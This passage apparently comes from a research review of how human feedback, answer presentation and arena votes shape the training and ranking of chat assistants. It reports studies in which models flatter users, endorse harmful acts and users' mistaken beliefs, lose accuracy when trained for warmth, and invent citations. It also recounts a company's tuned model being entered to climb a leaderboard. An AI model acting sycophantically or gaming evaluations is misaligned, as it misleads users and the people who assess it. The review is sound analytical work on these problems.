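| Ranking with ties | No clear difference | Better |

Even the photo result is hard to interpret, because it was measured using feedback from the interfaces being tested. Higher values may mean that the photos were better, or that people place photos higher when they sort them into labelled boxes. Measures independent of the interface, such as a photo's brightness or a summary's overlap with one by a human writer, showed few differences. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between ranking with distances and choosing between two options in either task. Participants felt they had given clearer feedback when ranking photos with distances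 (83 against 69 out of 100), but not when ranking text.

Ou and colleagues recommend asking users to choose between two options when speed matters, and to rank options with distances when a system can ask only a few questions. This advice is reasonable for images but weaker for chat, where users have to read every extra answer.

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked ten experts to judge clips of a simulated hopping robot, either in pairs or by comparing whole groups of clips. In the same 21 minutes, the group method produced 86.7% more preferences and had a lower error rate (10.8%, against 12.8% for pairs). But one judgement about two groups counts as many preferences, and these overlap. In a simulation that allowed each method the same number of preferences, groups selected by an algorithm trained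 worse robots than pairs did. Groups picked by simulated users did somewhat better than pairs, but the difference was not significant. The experts could also judge a hopping robot at a glance, unlike a four-paragraph answer about tenancy law.

### Answer order and ties

Several recent tests of how the order of two answers shown together affects which one is chosen used AI judges instead of people, so their figures do not carry over to users. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order changed their choice in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the set-up.

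The direction of the bias also varies. Earlier studies mostly found that AI judges favour the first answer, but *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) reports a preference for the second. Agreement with human labels rose from 63.0% to 69.3% when the answer that people preferred moved from first place to second. In lists of five answers, the effect can be small. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found that the answer in any given position came top between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, compared with 20% if position made no difference. The human crowdworkers who compared Alpaca's answers chose the second in 37% of pairs and the first in 32%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

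If a product always put the new model's answer second, users' preference for the second answer would count as support for the new model. Randomising the order keeps this bias from favouring one model, but votes that depend on position still provide no information about quality.

A tie option spares people and AI judges an arbitrary choice, but the usual loss for training on choices doesn't handle ties, so Bansal and colleagues dropped them. GPT-3.5 had produced ties in about 47% of comparisons, partly because the researchers recorded a tie whenever its verdict changed with the order of the responses. Dropping ties makes preferences look stronger than they are. Suppose that of 100 users, 30 prefer style A, 20 prefer style B and 50 see no difference. Without the ties, A wins 60% of votes and leads by 0.41 points in the reward model. If each tie counts as half a vote for both, A wins 55% and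 leads by 0.20. Discarding the indifferent users has the same effect on the style of the best policy under the KL penalty as halving β.

### Changing how annotators judge

Developers normally try to fit the reward model to the way people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make people choose the way the reward model assumes. Participants compared short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid, where moves lose points and reaching the goal earns many. Because the researchers had taught everyone the scoring beforehand, they knew what participants were supposed to value.

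Two people who agree on the points can still prefer different paths. One may add up the points each path has collected so far, which the researchers call partial return, while the other looks at how far the driver's decisions fall short of the best possible ones, which they call regret. A path that picks up a nearby coin while heading away from the goal can have the better partial return even though its regret is worse. The difference largely disappears when people judge a single finished answer, as in most training of language models, but it could matter in long conversations. For example, an assistant that asks a tedious question now to give better advice later would be rated poorly on immediate outcomes, even though asking was a good decision.

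The team tried three ways of influencing the choices:

- **Displaying a number.** With about 40 people in each condition, showing the partial return or the regret beside each path moved choices towards that measure, although nobody told participants to use it.
- **Training.** With ten people in each condition, lessons in either method moved choices towards it. When participants went on to a different game, the lessons in partial return still had an effect and those in regret did not, possibly because regret is more tiring to calculate.
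- **Rewording the question.** With nine people in each condition, replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly towards partial return. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game that included chance events, with ten people in each condition, a question meant to promote a third method significantly moved choices towards regret instead.

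The samples for training and wording are too small to reliably estimate the size of these effects. The display result is better supported and the most relevant to product design. If a chat interface shows a confidence score or a count of sources beside an answer, users may rate that number along with the text.

Telling whether such interventions improve measurement or steer the answer requires an independent standard. The game's table of points provides one, and in most conditions the reward model led to better play when it learned from the influenced choices. The one exception was training in partial return. Participants who received it chose more in line with partial return, but reward models that learned from their choices did worse than those that learned from untrained participants. The researchers attributed this to a known weakness of partial return, which is that different scoring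 rules can explain the same choices. Making people conform to a model's assumptions therefore doesn't guarantee learning what they value.

A company that trains a chat assistant has no table of points to check its annotators' choices against. If it teaches annotators to prefer short answers, their choices will become more uniform and easier to predict, whether or not users want short answers. Agreement among annotators then measures how well they learned the guideline. Ratings from people who already know how the assistant's advice turned out would be a better check. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people changed their judgements because they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own view to teach it a norm. They conclude that a preference label is more like a survey response than an observation of a fixed taste.

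Steering can still be worthwhile. Asking "Which answer is more accurate?" leads raters to focus less on charm and more on accuracy, which users would probably want them to check. However, the resulting data are judgements of accuracy, so it would be inaccurate to describe them as user preferences.

### Letting users say more

Scores, choices and rankings do not record the reason for a judgement. Users can explain it in their next message, but *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports four obstacles, based on interviews with 16 users of chat assistants. When the assistant loses track of the goal, users start a new chat instead of correcting it. Because checking an answer is laborious, they rely on what one user called "a gut check". They may sense that something is wrong but be unable to say what. They also often give too little detail or just repeat the request. Most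 of the less experienced users did not know they could give feedback at all.

These habits also distort implicit feedback. A restarted chat can look like a new topic in the logs, and an answer that the user copies without checking looks like a success.

The team then built a prototype on top of GPT-4o. Users could highlight passages in green or red, attach comments to them, undo a step, compare versions side by side and ask for an explanation. A side panel asked clarifying questions when their feedback was vague, and another tool suggested improvements to a message before they sent it. Twenty people did one writing task with the prototype and another with ordinary ChatGPT. With the prototype, 58% of feedback messages referred to the goal of the task, compared with 32% with ChatGPT, and 91% said specifically what to change, compared with 66%. Messages were also longer, averaging 585 characters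 instead of 242. The share that was clearly worded was 85% with the prototype and 78% with ChatGPT, a difference that could be due to chance.

Although the feedback was better, participants rated the finished text and their own productivity about the same with both systems, and nine of the twenty felt that the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them. The prototype introduced all its tools together, so the effect of the highlights and comments can't be separated from that of the other tools. The participants came through mailing lists and internal channels at technology companies and universities, so they were probably more patient with such tools than most people. If only committed users write comments, detailed feedback will come from a narrower group than thumbs ratings do.

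Comments are attractive for training because they can separate judgements that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating combines. A tenant could mark the opening of an answer as clear and a legal deadline as wrong, which would give a reward model some evidence about the answer's benefit separate from its presentation. Sharma and colleagues proposed using such data in RLHF but did not train a model on it.

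Another approach is to have raters judge an answer in smaller parts. The feedback interface *DxHF* (2025) uses GPT-4o to split answers into separate claims. An instruction to add water and mix until the dough is firm becomes one claim about adding water and another about mixing. A rater can then reject one and accept the other, so a confident tone is less likely to lead them to accept a false statement along with true ones.

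Splitting an answer into claims also changes what the rater sees. In one of the examples that *DxHF* gives GPT-4o to imitate, a sentence about drivers yields both "must have his or her own ideas about what to do" and "must have ideas about what to do". A rater who went by the number of good claims would count almost the same point twice. The claims also drop the sentence's opening "That's why", which linked it to the argument before it. Losing that link matters little in a list of facts, but it matters more to a tenant deciding whether to sue, who needs to know whether the conclusion follows from the facts as well as whether each fact is true.

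## Experiments on how answers are presented

The experiments on feedback formats varied the question people were asked about the same answers. Other researchers have kept that question fixed and varied how an answer arrives, looks or sounds. Some of these features can be useful in themselves, as when a source link lets the user check a claim. The studies show which features affect ratings, but none of them trained a model on the ratings it collected, so they cannot show how that training would change a model's behaviour.

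### Speed and streaming

Most assistants stream their answers, showing the text on screen as the model writes it. A software fault on compar:IA, a French government website, created an unplanned test of what happens without streaming. Visitors to the site put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. From March 2026, the site saved money by reusing, at random, some answers that the same model had already given to the same question. The developers added pauses so that reused answers would stream like new ones, but the fault cut the pauses short. Reused answers took a median of 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for new ones.

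In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed 11,699 answers subject to this draw and 1,005 votes that picked a winner. Showing an answer all at once lowered its chance of winning by 26 percentage points, give or take about 9. Visitors had judged 265 stored texts in both forms, and these texts won 57% of the votes when streamed and 29% when shown at once. If the opponents were equally strong in both cases, showing a text at once lowered its score by about 1.2 points on the Bradley–Terry scale.

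The reasons voters gave for their votes were about content. When a text appeared all at once, voters were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. A reward model trained on these reasons as well as the votes would have learned about faults that the text did not have.

Part of the penalty came from the contrast with another answer still being written alongside. Thumbs-ups fell by 3.0 points, from 5.6%, when the other answer streamed, but by only 1.4 points when both answers appeared at once. The questions were also unusual, in that ten of them accounted for 62% of the answers and many were short questions that visitors asked in the same words, such as what the capital of France is.

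Some of streaming's advantage may be deserved, because people may find text easier to follow as it unfolds. They may also give credit for work they can see, and the votes do not distinguish between the two explanations. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people gave slightly higher ratings to texts that appeared just faster than average reading speed, which was also the pace they found most comfortable.

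A reward model that receives only the text of an answer cannot learn to score streamed answers higher. If a company reuses answers at random, any lower ratings users give them for not being streamed only add noise to the preference data. But if it reuses one model's answers more often than another's, the reward model may learn to give lower scores to the first model's style.

A longer delay before an answer starts can raise users' ratings of it. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people do writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, whose answers began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Ratings for thoughtfulness averaged 5.76 out of 7 at 2 seconds, 6.09 at 9 and 6.11 at 20. Usefulness rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9. Ratings of trust and clarity did not change significantly, and neither did the number of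 prompts people sent. Because the team tested seven ratings, the weaker result, for usefulness, could be due to chance.

The delay was artificial, so users only imagined the extra thoughtfulness. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. A pause could also help someone plan their next question, but only five people described using it that way. People don't always welcome delay. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), most participants said they would use the fastest agent and rejected the slowest.

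Chen and colleagues also studied slow answers, using 324,029 compar:IA conversations in which all answers streamed and busy servers delayed some of them. Slower answers gained no detectable advantage in votes. However, each doubling of the wait lowered the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.3 percentage points, from 23%, with most of the drop among the slowest fifth of conversations. A company that counts follow-up messages can therefore detect an effect of delay that it would miss if it relied on votes between two equally slow answers.

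### Reasoning, sources and stated confidence

Some assistants display their reasoning along with the answer, which should let users check it for mistakes. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested this with flawed chains of reasoning, asking participants whether they noticed an error, agreed with the answer and trusted the model. Trust depended mainly on whether people agreed with the answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. People who reported more trust also spotted fewer errors. This correlation does not show that trust made people careless, because someone who misses an error has less reason to distrust the model. Participants were poor at noticing missing steps, perhaps because readers fill such gaps themselves. A thumbs-up for an answer with visible reasoning may therefore be weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

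In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Citations raised trust even when they were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but they chose whether to check, so their doubts may have led them to check as well as resulted from checking.

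A link is useful if the page supports the claim, which users can't know without opening it. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) warns that generative AI frequently invents references. A model can learn to produce links, unlike streaming, so training on ratings from users who don't check them could reward invented links as much as real ones. Developers can reduce this risk by testing separately whether each link works and supports the sentence it follows.

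Longer explanations also make answers more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each person judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and saw the model's explanations but not its internal probabilities. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the model's internal probability was higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time. The estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations were higher for the right answer 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

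For 179 participants, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how confidently they were worded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and the model's confidence. Participants' confidence rose with length, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not. They ranked the right answer above the wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the shortest version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

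Participants' confidence in the answers also rose as the wording went from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure". The researchers had assigned the wording regardless of whether the answer was right, so participants were giving credit for sounding sure. However, they rated how likely an answer was to be correct, not how satisfied they were with it. Satisfaction may also depend on how useful an answer is, since a student who gives a long explanation a thumbs-up may have learned something from it.

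Stated confidence is more useful when it matches the model's internal probability. Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched this probability, and found that people's confidence in these cases followed accuracy more closely and that they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so recognising a doubtful answer did not help them find a better one.

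A model can express uncertainty honestly without lowering its ratings. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty raised satisfaction, trust and accuracy. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites work from before large language models in which showing confidence as a percentage improved people's performance and helped them judge when to trust a system.

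The effect of displaying uncertainty depends on the format. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that two of three ways of displaying an AI's uncertainty lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, by 0.16 and 0.29 points on a five-point scale. The drop was not significantly different when the AI was right, and users don't benefit from becoming less sure of a correct answer.

### Advice that takes the user's side

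A reply that takes the user's side changes the content of the advice as well as its tone. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often AI models do this. They tested 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and calculated the share of replies taking a side that explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

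On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models' endorsement rate was 48 percentage points above the human rate of 39%. The team also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by people the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

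The Decoder quotes one of the study's examples, in which someone asked whether it was okay to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o wrote, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable", and criticised the park for having no bins.

The paper's main claim is that models endorse users' actions 49% more often than humans do. This seems to mean percentage points, because the human rate on the forum posts was zero and a relative increase over zero is undefined. The rates also exclude replies that took no explicit side, which were common. The median model took a side on only 885 of the advice requests and 1,432 of the harmful statements.

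Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts taken from the forum, then read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a model that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not. The table shows the estimated effect of sycophantic replies, in points on seven-point scales.

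| | Imagined conflict, varying tone | Imagined conflict, varying stated source | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

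Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. After a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

People thus gave better ratings to advice that made them less willing to put things right. This looks harmful in the imagined conflicts, since forum readers had agreed that the person was at fault. The live chats are harder to judge because some participants may have been in the right, and supporting them could have been the better advice. The study also measured what people intended to do and did not check whether they later apologised or came back to the model.

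The experiments also did not include a neutral reply, because Cheng and colleagues noted that people often read neutral replies as approval. The higher ratings may therefore mean that people like affirmation, dislike criticism, or both. The effect on apologies is ambiguous in the same way, since disapproval may have made people more willing to apologise than they were at the start.

There is little randomised evidence that users rate flattering answers lower. The nearest result is from the experiment that varied tone, in which a warm, human-like style reduced the gain in trust in the adviser's integrity by about 0.57 points, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 1.14. Perhaps approval seems less sincere when it is obviously warm. The warm style did not cause a similar drop in ratings of quality or intentions to return.

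People complain about flattery in deployed products only when they notice it, and participants in these experiments often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that varied the stated source, sycophancy had a larger effect on participants who saw the adviser as objective. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their ratings of the reply but did not significantly reduce its influence on their judgement.

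Cheng and colleagues argue that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards appeasement. The ratings in their study make this plausible, but rewards for accuracy or safety could offset a half-point gap in perceived quality. Each participant also saw only one kind of advice, and the flattery might be easier to notice if people chose between two replies side by side.

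### Training a model to sound warm

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the answers but kept the verdict fixed. A warm style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. But when developers train a model to sound warm, its verdicts can change along with its wording.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effects of training for warmth on GPT-4o and four models with downloadable weights. They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts, then trained each model to imitate the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

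The warm models had higher error rates than the originals, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract gives a higher range for the increase, 10 to 30 points.

The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and to 11 points when it included a wrong belief. The Oxford Internet Institute, where the study was done, gives an example in which most models dismiss the idea that coughing prevents a heart attack, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

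Several checks suggest that warmth caused the increase in errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, errors ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than in the original models. Warm replies were shorter, but errors still rose by 7.0 points after adjusting for length. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. The warm and cold styles may also have differed in other ways, so the checks cannot fully isolate the effect of warmth.

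The training used imitation, without user ratings. The study did not measure how a kind tone helps users, such as by comforting someone in distress or encouraging them to describe a symptom they would otherwise keep to themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm, honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but did not test this. All five models date from 2024, and companies may use more elaborate training that avoids some of the loss.

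The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one did worse on general knowledge. A company that picked the warmer of two versions because users liked it could therefore release a less accurate assistant without seeing any change in its usual benchmark scores.

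## What large collections of votes show

Most experiments on presentation change one or two features and observe a few hundred people. Public arenas, websites where anyone can compare two AI models, have gathered far more judgements, on questions that visitors chose themselves. But arenas don't randomize the length of answers or their use of bold text, so the votes show which features are associated with winning, not whether they cause it.

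In an arena, a visitor types a prompt and gets two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models before voting for one or declaring a tie, and sees the models' names only after voting. The best-known arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, became LMArena and is now called Arena.

Arenas turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a single strength, β, for all its answers. Unlike a plain win rate, this accounts for how strong each model's opponents were. Sites usually rescale the strengths so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On that scale, a lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of votes.

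### Adjusting a ranking for style

Style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced for Chatbot Arena, adds visible differences between the two answers to the same regression:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …)

Each Δ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the amount of bold text, measured in standard deviations. The coefficient γ is the change in the log-odds of winning associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that difference, with the models and the other differences held fixed. The strengths β estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. The idea comes from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which estimated how an AI judge would have chosen if both answers had been equally long.

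Suppose model A wins 60% of votes against model B, and A's answers typically have one standard deviation more bold text. If that much extra bold text is associated with 19% higher odds of winning, the adjusted ranking lowers A's expected win rate to 56% and its lead from about 70 rating points to 40. The calculation is the same whether the bold text swayed voters or helped them find what they needed.

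### Bold text, length and vocabulary

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) applied this method to 137,113 French-language votes on 116 models from compar:IA, the French government's arena. They left out ties and measured only the text on screen when the visitor voted. The table shows how much higher the odds of winning were for each standard-deviation increase in a feature.

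| Feature | On its own | With other formatting included | With length and language also included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

A 19.0% increase in the odds raises a 50% win rate to 54%. This advantage is small, but in the formal models, training can turn a style preference of about that size into a strong habit.

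Most of the formatting figures shrink from left to right because long answers also tend to have more headers, lists and bold text. When a feature is tested on its own, its figure includes the effects of everything that usually accompanies it. The last column uses the 127,092 votes with complete measurements. On those votes, the figure for bold text with only formatting included was 20.4%, so the change in sample does not explain the fall to 11.0%. The remaining figure for lists could be due to chance.

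Vocabulary variety is the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, so it is nearly independent of an answer's length. It had the largest positive association with winning in the full model, and the association held when variety was measured in several other ways. Varied vocabulary may be pleasant to read, but the measure also rises when an answer uses more specific terms, so it may partly reflect content.

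The link between bold text and winning was much weaker in longer conversations. In the full model, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when visitors voted after a single prompt, and 3.1% higher odds when they voted after two or more. The link between vocabulary variety and winning changed little (16.2% and 13.7%). Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that visible structure may influence votes more when voters have little else to judge by. However, visitors chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different tasks or been more careful readers from the start.

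The link also varied by subject. Bold text was associated with 44% higher odds in questions about law and justice, compared with 15% in education. These estimates are not adjusted for length or language, and those for the smaller subjects are imprecise.

Length had a far larger estimated effect in older results from Chatbot Arena. In LMSYS's regression, its coefficient was 0.249, equivalent to 28% higher odds of winning per standard deviation, while the coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were each about 0.03 or less. When the team left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. These figures are not directly comparable with compar:IA's, because LMSYS divided the difference between two answers by their total. A gap of 20 tokens (word fragments) therefore counted for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

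Tone also correlates with winning. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) used an AI model to classify the tone of answers and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes. In a regression that also included length and formatting, tone had coefficients of at most 0.04 in either direction, compared with 0.24 for length, and the number of emojis made almost no difference.

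Analyses of tone can mislead if they ignore what the prompt asked for. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena's *Sentiment Control* attributes to prompts such as "Roast me". Those voters were rewarding a model for doing what they had asked, so a developer would be wrong to read the figure as a general taste for hostility.

### Bias or quality

Two explanations fit the results on formatting and length. Voters may like bold text and long answers whatever they contain, in which case style control removes a bias. Or better answers may tend to be longer and more clearly structured, in which case it removes part of the real difference in quality. An answer that tells the tenant when a landlord may keep a deposit, and what evidence each side needs, will be longer than one that just says no. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer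 both longer and more accurate.

Style control assigns everything that goes with length and formatting to presentation, p, but one compar:IA result suggests that some of it belongs to benefit, b. Among shorter answers, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with only 6.3% among longer answers. This would make sense if short answers often leave out something the user needs.

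Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether style control makes rankings agree better with tests of ability that don't depend on votes, as it should if it removes only bias. Their full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten or more places. Models with heavily formatted answers fell, and more concise models rose. Across the 38 models that appeared in both, the raw ranking correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.70, and the full adjustment lowered it to 0.64. The formatting adjustment also lowered the correlation with all six other benchmarks tested, while the full adjustment raised it on one.

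None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance. The benchmarks covered few models and test skills such as mathematics and coding, which many visitors' questions do not involve. The comparison with the Epoch index also left out two of the models whose ranks changed most under style control, which compar:IA's live ranking applies by default. In July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked first with style control and would have ranked 47th without it, while Mistral Medium 2508 ranked 28th and would have ranked second.

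Separating the explanations would require an experiment that varied only the formatting. Until someone runs one, publishing both rankings, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend, is more informative than choosing one. The gap between the rankings measures how much a model's position depends on style, but not how much of that style is useful.

Arenas also adjust for features of their own interfaces. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes an arena that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. On compar:IA, the answer on the left won 49.9% of votes, so position made no detectable difference. But Arena found a bias towards the left when it began turning some ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons partway through. In those votes, models also had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena has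 corrected for both biases since May 2026 by adding terms to its regression, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The adjustments that one interface needs may be wrong for another. Arena noticed in August 2025 that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, and left style control off by default for its search ranking.

### Formatting preferences in reward models

A reward model trained on votes can learn voters' preference for formatting, whether or not the formatting is useful. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) traced this process from votes to trained assistants. In about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Voters also favoured bold text, lists and exclamation marks.

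The team then tested AI judges with pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. For each feature, they took 200 answers that had it and made copies without it. A judge that ignored formatting would prefer each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version in about 90% of pairs, and four of six public models trained to judge answers did so in more than 95%. One of the other two leaned towards plain text. For lists, the six models ranged from no preference to choosing the list 94% of the time. The wording in each pair was identical, so differences in content cannot explain these results, as they might in arena votes. The test did not measure how people would choose between the same pairs.

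Very little data was enough to create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every example with bold text or lists from a set of training data, and a reward model trained on the rest preferred bold text in 57.5% of pairs. They then added pairs in which the formatted copy of an answer always won. When these made up 0.7% of the data, a few hundred pairs at most, the new reward model preferred bold text in 88% of cases. The same share of pairs with lists raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. The experiment doesn't show how strongly ordinary votes would bias a reward model, because real votes are a much less consistent signal. The answer with more bold text often loses, and the two answers also differ in content.

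After the team trained assistants with these reward models, the assistants used more bold text and lists, even when the reward model had seen no formatted examples. Methods that kept scoring the assistant's newest answers during training increased formatting more than a method that scored a fixed set of answers once. Companies that repeatedly retrain on new user reactions are closer to the first kind of method.

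Deleting all formatted examples was a poor remedy because it removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate on a standard test. Zhang and colleagues had more success training a reward model to produce two scores, one for quality and one for formatting. They trained the sum of the scores to predict GPT-4's choices in the training data, and penalized the model when the quality score rose or fell with the amount of formatting. This reduced the preference for bold text from 89% of pairs to 54.5% with little loss of accuracy. But like style control, the method would also remove any real benefit of formatting from the quality score.

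Other studies suggest that the problem is broader than bold text and lists. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) reports that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well models behave. In Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2025), crowdworkers, experts and AI models judged deliberately flawed answers, and sometimes rated those with factual errors above those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. In the compar:IA votes, bold text was still associated with winning in 2026, but the votes do not show how far current reward models have learned to favour it.

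### Agreement and truth in preference data

Preference data can also reward agreeing with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 pairs of answers from data that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. The researchers used a regression to predict people's choices from these comparisons.

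A single feature changed the chance that people preferred an answer by up to about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. People were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data (72%), so the 23 features captured much of what that model had learned. GPT-4 labelled the features, so any labelling mistakes would affect the estimates.

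The effect of training is hard to predict when both agreement and truth are rewarded. The team tested this with a reward model that was trained partly on the same data and that Anthropic had used for its assistant Claude 2. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model made that model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to give warmer feedback on texts that users said they liked. Some sycophancy existed before reinforcement learning, so ratings were not its only source.

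Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts stating 266 common misconceptions and asked crowdworkers to choose between a persuasive answer that agreed and one that corrected the mistake and explained why. People usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. On the hardest group, the Claude 2 reward model scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. The crowdworkers could not look anything up. Because they had not stated the misconceptions themselves, the experiment does not show how users who hold a mistaken belief would vote.

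### Competing for votes

Arena votes can influence products even if no developer trains on them, because a high rank is good publicity. In early April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* recounts that users were confused because the model did not seem better than lower-ranked models. The arena version, which Meta had "optimized for conversationality", was not the one it had released to the public.

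In a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the public version to the site and promised to change its rules. The customised version was one of the models that dropped in rank when LMArena adjusted for style and tone. This fits the idea that style and tone accounted for part of its success, but the adjustment cannot separate them from quality.

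Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the Llama 4 entry was part of a wider practice. They analysed data on 2 million contests and identified 27 unreleased models that Meta had tested anonymously on the site shortly before the Llama 4 launch. When a company tests many versions and publishes only the best score, the top version may have been lucky in its votes, or voters may really prefer it. Luck inflates the score only until enough new votes arrive, but a real preference lasts and can determine which model the company releases.

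To measure the effect of luck, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is unsurprising. Even so, a company could gain a few places by entering the same model twice. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points.

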